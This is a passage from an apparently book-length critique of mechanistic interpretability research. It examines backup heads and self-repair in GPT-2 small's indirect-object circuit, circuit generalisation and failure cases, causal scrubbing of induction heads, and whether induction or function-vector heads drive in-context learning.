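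Wang and colleagues had seen a sign of this. Their appendix notes that the negative heads did less harm after the knockout and that head 10.7 even began to help. But the name "backup" drew attention to heads that seemed to take over from the ones removed.

Backup heads attend less to "Mary" when the name movers copy it. Ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads were responding to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit for "Mary". Removing that part made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must depend mainly on other information in the output, which the experiment did not identify.

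### Repair without a repairer

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on general text rather than special sentences. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

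Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better after a head was removed. Rushing and Nanda thought such a noisy process was unlikely to have a single explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One involves no reaction from any head or neuron. The rescaling of the final vector, which researchers often treat as a constant, divides it by a number S that depends on the vector's length. An ablation can shorten the vector, which reduces S to a smaller value S′ and so enlarges everything that remains. If the ablated head has no other effect on later components,

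change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A researcher who expected it to fall by 0.5 would conclude that something had offset more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, on general text, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

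Rescaling matters less for the indirect-object result because it multiplies the logits of both names by the same factor. A 2% increase in scale would add only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

The other mechanism resembles copy suppression. Some neurons in later MLP layers partly cancel a head's output, and they cancel less when the head is ablated. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons usually account for much of this effect on any one token, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

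Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes how these heads behave on one set of sentences. They suggested that a task such as copying a name leaves a signal in the residual stream until some head does the task, and that several heads can respond to the signal. The earliest head normally responds first, but if a researcher ablates it, the signal persists and a later head responds. To test this, they gave the backup heads the vector that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy names. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such backups, so the idea would explain only some of what a model does.

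### Dormant heads or standing opposition

Two papers from 2026 re-examined the original circuit and defined backup heads differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) defines a backup head as a dormant part that ablation activates. A perfectly dormant head has no effect in the intact model, so measuring heads one at a time in that model cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant head. The paper's method measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

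The ranking identified the eight documented backup heads well. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

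On Gong and colleagues' sentences, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, so the backup heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backup heads' response accounts for part of the repair.

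They also added their eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups, and its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. These scores come only from removing the name movers, not the greedily chosen sets that produced the gap of 3.09.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that the later heads oppose the name movers' signal all the time, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than activating dormant heads. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares only two states, with the signal and without it. They therefore varied the signal gradually.

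To do this, they paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names had changed places, and recorded what the name movers wrote for each. They call the strength of the signal the dose, λ. At a dose of +1 a name mover has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from the partner sentence, and at 0 it is halfway between and favours neither name. A later head's contribution to the right answer should then follow

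E = own + γ × λ

The contribution E is the head's own part, which does not depend on the name movers, plus a fixed gain γ (gamma) times the dose. If γ is negative, the head is a counterweight and contributes less when the name movers' signal is stronger.

A hypothetical head with an own part of 0.10 and a gain of −0.08 contributes 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 in normal operation, so a researcher would probably call it inactive. If she removes the name movers' signal, the dose falls to 0 and the head contributes 0.10, as though a spare had switched on. But at a dose of 0.5 it contributes 0.06, halfway between the two values. A head that stayed dormant until the signal was nearly gone would still contribute about 0.02 at that dose.

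Ahmad and colleagues first tested the formula on true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later components followed it. In GPT-2 small they varied the two name movers in layer 9 and examined the ten heads in later layers that they could influence. Seven of the ten followed the formula, all with negative gains. The team fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and these also predicted the contributions it later measured at +0.5 and −0.5. Head 10.7 had a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude.

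One of the three exceptions, the other negative head, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it received the signal mainly through head 10.7, so they controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, and the response became linear. The gains of the other heads hardly changed. This is how a repair should work, because the explanation named a specific head and the experiment could have shown that head to be irrelevant.

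The count of seven depends on the choice of fit and reference sentence. If the team leaves the normal dose out of the fit, two of the seven heads no longer qualify, and one head that the name movers cannot influence newly qualifies. With a different reference sentence, all ten qualify. The tests also do not show that the relationship is exactly a straight line. On the true-or-false questions, a gentle curve predicted the intermediate doses better than a straight line. Either shape is evidence against a sudden switch.

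The two readings describe the intact model differently. If backup heads are dormant, researchers can keep the original account of normal operation and need only add what happens after heads are removed. If the later heads always oppose the name movers, their output depends on the name movers in every sentence, and the original account left out that dependence.

The evidence so far, including some cited for the other side, favours standing opposition. The eight backup heads in the July experiments were already contributing 0.57 before any ablation, so as a group they were not dormant. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs should do damage under either explanation.

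But the October result covers only four of the eight original backup heads (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9), which follow the formula. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, although they are among the four that Wang and colleagues had found most similar to name movers. The other two, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Heads in the same layer read the same input and cannot affect one another, so ablating the name movers cannot change the output of 9.0 and 9.7, only what later layers do with it. These two therefore cannot be backups in the sense of heads that start copying names when the name movers fail.

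### How good was the repair?

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption they blamed for the wrong prediction. They measured the other heads again after the knockout and found that several had become more important. A sceptic could confirm this without accepting the rest of their account of the circuit. They did not test whether dropout caused this change, but they called it a hypothesis, and it was specific enough for others to refute.

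Adding the eight backup heads to the circuit led to few new predictions. Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause the model to make mistakes, but that prediction came from the duplicate-token heads, not the backups. The new predictions came from later work. *Copy Suppression* explained a head's behaviour on ordinary text as well as in these sentences, and the dose formula predicted measurements that nobody had yet made. By Lakatos's standard the sequence of repairs has been progressive, even though the first repair was little more than a list of the heads that had made the original prediction fail.

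The claim about the name movers became narrower. They are the main heads that write the answer in the intact model, but the model can produce the answer without them. The paper states this, but a reader who knows the circuit only as "the 26 heads that identify indirect objects" could easily miss it. The explanations of self-repair now cover many models, but each accounts for only part of the effect.

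Better hypotheses replaced the dropout hypothesis. The enlarged circuit also did better than the simpler one on the random and by-class tests, but not on the greedy search. The gap there, 3.09, is a much larger anomaly than the one that led to the backup heads. An account that mispredicts a model's response to damage by 87% of the original score can't explain that response, and explaining self-repair in the name movers has not closed the gap.

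## Indirect objects: new prompts and the model's own mistakes

An account can fail a knockout test and still describe the intact model correctly. An account that fails on new sentences is harder to defend this way, because researchers can run the intact model on them and compare its answers with what the account implies.

### When both names repeat

According to Wang and colleagues, their circuit lists the names, removes any that repeats and outputs the one that is left. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", both names appear twice, so removing the repeated ones leaves nothing to output. On prompts like this, a model that worked this way would have no basis for choosing "Mary" over "John", so its average logit difference should be close to 0 and it should pick the wrong name about half the time.

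Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this because they expected GPT-2 small to do badly on them, and it did. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The drop depended on which name the extra sentence mentioned. When it mentioned John instead of Mary, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64, and the wrong name had the higher logit 0.4% of the time.

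The researchers used the account to pick out a kind of sentence that would cause trouble. Repeating Mary did cause mistakes, as they predicted, although they concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. The procedure gives no answer for these sentences, so read strictly, the account predicts that the model will have no preference between the names. But the model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time.

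Their more detailed description of the heads does not settle the matter either. The S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, send them two signals. One carries the name itself and the other carries the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

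Each signal is +1 when it is normal and −1 when it points to the other name. If only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name even though the name signal was still correct.

In a sentence where both names repeat, the S-inhibition heads could pass on either of two positions, depending on where they attend. Wang and colleagues list these heads' attention patterns among the things they do not understand, so their account had a gap at the step that decides the answer. They noticed that on the new sentences the heads also attended to the second "Mary", and said this was beyond their analysis.

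### A circuit that beats the model

Two years later, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) returned to these sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found that GPT-2 small was still right about 89% of the time where the procedure gives no answer. They also found that the original circuit, run alone, did better than the full model. When the correct name appeared twice, the circuit's logit difference was 2.72 and the full model's was 2.12. When it appeared three times, the circuit's was 3.17 and the full model's was 1.23, a faithfulness of 259%.

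They traced this to the ablation and called the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject, John.

1. The circuit contains heads at particular positions, not everywhere in the sentence. Its duplicate-token and induction heads belong to it only at the second "John".
2. In the full model, the same heads also operate at the second "Mary", where they can record that Mary has occurred before.
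3. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replace everything outside it with averages. This erases the record of Mary's repetition.
4. The S-inhibition heads now receive information about only one repeated name, John, and steer the name movers away from it.
5. The name movers copy "Mary", with nothing to count against her.

The circuit does well because the ablation removes the information that makes the sentence hard. This would also explain why the gap widens when the name appears three times. Another "Mary" gives the full model more evidence against the right answer, but the circuit never receives it.

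Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits from scratch on the new sentences. They found all the original heads again, with 10 extra connections when the name was doubled and 20 when it was tripled. These larger circuits reached about 77% of the model's logit difference instead of exceeding it, as expected if the missing connections had caused the inflated scores. They conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", since the model reuses all of the circuit's components and only adds inputs to them.

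That conclusion is fair as a statement about which heads the model uses. The same heads might not have mattered on a new kind of sentence, and a different set would have seriously undermined the account. But the published circuit does not match the model on these sentences, since a score of 259% is too high to count as a match. The procedure does worse because it gives no answer at all. Nainani and colleagues leave to future work how the model chooses between two repeated names, which is the question the procedure was meant to answer.

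The claim that "the circuit generalizes" therefore survives the refutation only because "circuit" has changed meaning. In 2022 the word meant a set of heads together with a claim about what they compute, but here it means only the heads. This is not quite monster-barring, because Nainani and colleagues say openly that the procedure should fail on the awkward sentences and do not exclude them from the task. Still, the account now describes where the model finds the name and no longer explains how. Someone who reads only that the circuit generalizes will probably think that the explanation does too.

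### Same heads, different inputs

An informal experiment on an online forum hints at what the procedure leaves out. It compared sentences that had the extra "Mary" inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", with twins that had a neutral word such as "Cedar" in the same slot. Over 128 matched pairs, accuracy fell from 95.4% with the neutral word to 94.5% with the repeated name, a difference of about one sentence. The average logit difference fell by only 0.23.

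The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as they respond to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Detecting a repeated name is apparently not enough to suppress it. The procedure treats "Mary was tired" and "Mary Park" alike, since each adds one "Mary", yet the first kind of addition hurt performance far more in Wang and colleagues' experiment than the second did here. The templates differed and the forum author did no patching, so this is only tentative evidence that the role a name plays in the sentence matters as well as how often it occurs.

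There is also direct evidence that the same heads can work in different ways, even on the standard sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For every head that attended strongly to some word, they split the attention into contributions from earlier components, then removed the largest contributions until the attention fell below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend to that word.

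In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names. The name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word. Head 9.9 then attends from the last word to "Kelly". This cannot work when the right name comes first, so in those sentences 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about repetition and parallel structure.

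The labels are the weakest part of this result, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the team's interpretability test. But the two groups do not depend on the labels, since the team sorted the circuits by the signals themselves. If head 9.9 identifies the name in two ways on the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, finding all the original heads on new sentences is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

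### Ordinary sentences that break the circuit

A doubled name is at least an unusual input, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for failures among sentences from the original templates. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* tests the circuit's worst performance instead of its average. They paired each of 1,000 sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences for resample ablation, which gave a million combinations. For each one, they computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are that equals 0 when they are identical.

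The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. The worst case came from a seemingly simple sentence, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

These replacements were arguably harsher than the usual ones, since they could change the place and the object as well as the names. But the account gives the place and the object no part in finding the name, so replacing them should do no harm. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept both the same, the circuit did better on average, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In such cases the circuit confidently repeated the subject or gave a name from the replacement sentence.

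They ran the same test on a circuit for a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes phrases like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The worst divergence was 5.31, and the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten worst cases. A circuit can evidently do much better on this test than the indirect-object circuit did.

The paper suggests that the bad cases have romantic objects in common, and proposes that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when someone gives a kiss or a necklace. Six of the ten worst combinations fit, but four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the remaining four of the ten involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the replacement sentence mentions only men, so gender may matter as much as romance. The romance hypothesis is easy to test by varying the object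 and the names separately.

### The wrong answers

The object is also linked to the model's own failures. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences, each with one of eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. When they generated new sets of sentences, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so many of the failures may have been ordinary words and not the wrong name. Even so, the procedure gives no reason for the object to matter.

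Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the wrong sense of "keys" might be interfering with the search for the name. They had used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and a direction labelled "cryptographic keys" was about 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes. Deleting that direction should then have helped, but accuracy on the keys sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. On four of the five sets of sentences, a different direction had the strongest association with failure. They dropped the explanation and kept the finding about keys, and their paper reports both. None of the other responses to a failed prediction about this task was as clear-cut.

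Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, so an error always means the model preferred the subject. GPT-2 small made 884 such errors in 100,000 sentences. The team tested the original circuit and circuits from three automated methods, which all look for a circuit that matches the model's full set of probabilities, whether or not the model is right. Under mean ablation, the four kinds of circuit agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit that reached 41.7% kept 6,498 connections, while the other automated circuits kept 402 or fewer.

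Agreement on the model's correct answers is weaker evidence for a mechanistic account than it seems. A person following the three-step procedure by hand would agree with the model on every standard sentence it gets right, but would not reproduce any of its errors. She would match it more than 99% of the time without knowing anything about how it works internally.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit failed to reproduce errors because the model's preference was weak enough for any small disturbance to reverse it. They paired each error with a correct answer for which the model's preference was equally weak. The original circuit still reproduced 94.9% of those correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so weak preferences alone don't explain the gap. The rarity of errors in the data used to find circuits doesn't fully explain it either. When the team made errors count for half of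 the total in one automated search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

The model's failure rate depends on whether someone hands over keys or flowers, so its mistakes are not random. They point to something in the computation that the account has left out. If the mistakes were random, an account of how the model succeeds could reasonably omit them.

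### A repair or a larger fit

To find the missing part, Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 possible additions to the original circuit, each of them one head at one kind of position. They searched for a set that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. The search added 63 parts to the original 26. On 26,000 new sentences, the model made 225 errors, and the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

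With the additions, the account matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement with the model improved by only 31 sentences in 26,000, so a single average would have hidden nearly all of the change.

A circuit more than three times the size, chosen from thousands of candidates for its score on errors, ought to score better on errors. The new sentences rule out simple memorising, and several other checks bear on whether the search found anything real:

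| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Add random parts with a similar structure | 17% to 41% of errors reproduced |
| Keep the old circuit and tilt its output towards the subject | 20.4% of errors reproduced |
| Switch to resample ablation, which the search had not used | Errors reproduced rise from 40.9% to 60.9% |
| Try another 5,200 sentences | Loss on correct answers is 0.85 points, above the 0.5 the team had allowed |

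Size alone accounts for some of the gain, but not most of it. The median random extension doubled the original figure to 29%. Based on the last check, the loss of correct answers may be greater than the main test suggests.

The added heads' behavior is the better evidence that this is a repair. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly answers "Courtney". According to Zhang and colleagues, some of the added heads carry information about the object (the bone), which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to the subject and copy it. To test this, the team left the sentence unchanged but gave the added heads the information they would have retrieved if the object had been a snack. This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When the team also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs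 fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which shows that much of the object's influence passes through those heads.

The revised account includes a route by which the object, which had no role in the original, can change the answer. It also agrees with the findings of two other teams that were looking for different things. By Popper's rule, the additions make the account more testable, which merely enlarging the circuit would not do.

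So far, though, the account has passed this test only on cases chosen in its favour. The 137 errors are the ones that the enlarged circuit had already reproduced, and the snack experiment was run on that circuit, not on the full model. Another 56 errors in the same test remain unexplained. Zhang and colleagues also do not know which property of a bone matters, so the account cannot yet be used to predict which objects will cause errors. A stricter test would be to choose new objects, use the added heads to predict which ones will make GPT-2 small give the wrong name, and then run the model.

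## Induction heads: an account refined against a score, then narrowed

The indirect-object circuit contains induction heads, which help it detect a repeated name. Transformer language models with at least two layers generally have such heads, which usually continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Researchers have proposed a detailed account of how they do this, and have also made the much larger claim that induction heads are responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

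### Two heads that copy together

Suppose a text contains a token A followed by B, and A later appears again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. In a story about the Dursleys, for instance, a tokenizer may split the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name comes up again and the model has read as far as "urs", the head raises the logit for "ley". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

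1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head stores the information that "urs" came just before.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head compares the current token with what every earlier position has stored about its predecessor. The match is at "ley", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output.

Every attention head computes three kinds of vectors for the comparison and the copying. The query, at the current position, represents what to search for (here "urs"). The head compares the query with the key at each earlier position (here the matching key represents "preceded by urs"). It then copies the value from the position it attends to (here "ley").

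The procedure works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested each head on a repeated random sequence. They counted it as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence and raised that token's logit. This definition doesn't specify how the head does this. The team saw signs that some heads in GPT-2 get the same result another way, by finding the position of the earlier A and attending to the next position.

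### A score for a whole hypothesis

Causal scrubbing, the test that Variengien applied to the indirect-object circuit, gives a complete explanation a single score. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A researcher draws one graph of the network's computation and another of her interpretation, then matches their parts. This commits her to the claim that anything her interpretation leaves out doesn't matter.

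Redwood's example is a small network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second number in the same way, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should do no harm when the network runs on 5, 6, 7:

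- The researcher can give A the value it has on 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3.
- She can give C its value on any input at all.

An algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once, choosing the other inputs at random. The researcher then measures how well the scrubbed network performs, usually by its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The score is

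recovered loss = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

where the baseline is the loss after she has cut the connection she wants to explain. With an invented baseline of 3.0, an original loss of 2.0 and a scrubbed loss of 2.4, the hypothesis recovers 0.6 / 1.0, or 60%. A scrubbed loss of 1.9 would give 110%, and one of 3.2 would give −20%. The appendix to the method, *Causal scrubbing*, warns that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction. A score of 60% doesn't mean that the researcher has explained 60% of the mechanism.

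A hypothesis that everything matters permits no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is specific, and even a specific hypothesis can score well when it is wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs whose correct explanation was known. Some false hypotheses recovered the full loss because scrubbing helped on some inputs and hurt on others, and the effects cancelled out. A low score is easier to interpret, since a complete and correct hypothesis should not produce one.

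### From 35% to 89%

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the three-step account on a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLP layers. The team used ordinary web text and kept only predictions that followed tokens after which copying tends to help. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text instead, leaving a gap of 0.053 for the hypotheses to explain.

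The standard account implies that queries and values come straight from the tokens, and that keys come only from the previous-token head. Scrubbing based on this account recovered 35% of the gap. Each row of the table shows the percentage recovered when the team scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys or values alone, and then to all three together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
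| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. The previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token run without scrubbing | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
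| 4. As in 2, but the heads that attend to copies behave as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| 5. As in 4, but the previous-token head has a typical and an atypical mode | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

Most of these changes have a plausible reason. Three tokens might matter because a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence that "ley" will follow than a match on "urs" alone. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which gives nearly the same output as attending to the current token only. The last change reflects the previous-token head's odd behaviour around quotation marks, full stops and a few short words.

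Hypothesis 3 had the best score, but the team was unhappy with it because it didn't specify enough about what the unscrubbed heads were doing. Hypothesis 4 scored five points lower but was more definite, which made it the best step in the series by Popper's rule.

The team reports no check of its refinements on fresh text. The texts came from validation data, but the team refined its hypotheses on them "using the scrubbed expectation as a guide." It also paired each text with the same unrelated text in every experiment, which makes the scores easier to compare but means the team could have fitted its choices to those particular pairs. The early refinements are general enough that overfitting probably explains little of the rise in the score. The last one is more doubtful because the list of odd tokens came from examining where the head did not behave as expected. Testing on fresh text would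 have settled this with little effort, and testing on a second model trained from a different random start would have been better.

Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers behind Olsson and colleagues' paper, and they guessed roughly how low the first score would be. They evidently regarded the three-step story as a simplification, which a reader of the usual diagram might not realise.

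Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, described a more drastic response in a later review under Redwood Research's post. Shlegeris wrote that the post's core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field a few months later. Shlegeris also thought that few people had adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Even so, the best hypothesis for one of the simplest language models studied needed several qualifications and still left a tenth of the gap unexplained.

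### Most in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might be the mechanism for most of it, even in large models. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a text with the loss at the 500th:

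token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

After training, this was about 0.4 in models of many sizes, which means they typically gave the correct next token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

The team studied 34 models and found that the difference jumps from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, the same window in which induction heads appear. One-layer models show neither change, as the account predicts, because an induction head needs an earlier layer to store the preceding token. The team then removed that need by altering the attention heads so that each key could include information from the previous position. The account could easily have failed this test, but one-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it sooner.

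In small attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, removing induction heads also eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. For the largest models, the team had no ablations, only examples, such as a head in a model with 13 billion parameters that passed the copying test and also matched words across English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues therefore called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. They also suggested that the jump might instead mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

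Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning instead. A prompt such as "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Norway:" shows a few examples of a task, and the model has to answer "Oslo". Literal copying can't supply that answer because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues mentioned this meaning but chose the token-loss difference as the more general measure, remarking that overall loss correlates on average with performance on such tasks. Anyone who took their paper as an explanation of few-shot learning was relying on that correlation as an auxiliary hypothesis.

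### Heads that carry the task

In the rival account, few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffle the answers in those prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, insert the average output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 gives the head a score of 0.15.

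Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, they took the 2% of heads with the highest scores. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than about 90% to 95% of all heads, so a researcher who removes the top tenth of heads by induction score will often remove function-vector heads too.

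Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice. They used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt. They first chose which heads to remove by score alone. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. They then removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

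This is good evidence that pure induction heads are largely dispensable for few-shot learning in the larger models, but weaker evidence about heads that score well on both tests. Sparing such a head preserves whatever it does, including any copying, so the experiment can't show which of its functions few-shot learning depends on.

### The defence, and a problem with the measure

One defense of the original claim is that Olsson and colleagues never defined in-context learning as few-shot accuracy. On the token-loss difference, Yin and Steinhardt's results mostly agree with theirs, since in models above 345 million parameters removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads. But this gap shrank as models grew, and in the smallest models removing either type did little more damage than removing random heads.

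Other ablations give the defence some support. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models predicting artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models and dropped severely in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing random other heads had little effect. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova also found large performance losses on language and pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reply that earlier ablations, including Crosbie and Shutova's, did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, and a comparison with random heads doesn't separate them either.

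The token-loss difference may also overstate the importance of induction heads, because it ignores damage that is the same throughout a text. Suppose removing function-vector heads adds 0.5 to the loss at both token 50 and token 500. The difference doesn't change, so these heads appear to contribute nothing. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.2, even though removing them does less damage at both tokens.

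Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. But in the ordinary model, removing 9% of heads raised the loss at individual positions more if they were function-vector heads than if they were induction heads, even late in the text. The other two models reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same block twice. In those models, induction heads eventually mattered more for later tokens. Which heads drive in-context learning therefore depends on how the model is built as well as on the measure.

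### Do induction heads turn into something else?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first scored highly on induction, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone, which models use early and partly replace once they develop the more effective mechanism. They also considered whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but removing the ones with low induction scores still did a lot of damage, which counts against that idea. Some function-vector heads never scored highly on induction, which is a difficulty for the stepping-stone conjecture. To test the conjecture, they suggested suppressing induction heads during training.

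Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment very close to this. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, but gave one no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens it could have predicted by copying. That model was much worse at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the attention half of the induction test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

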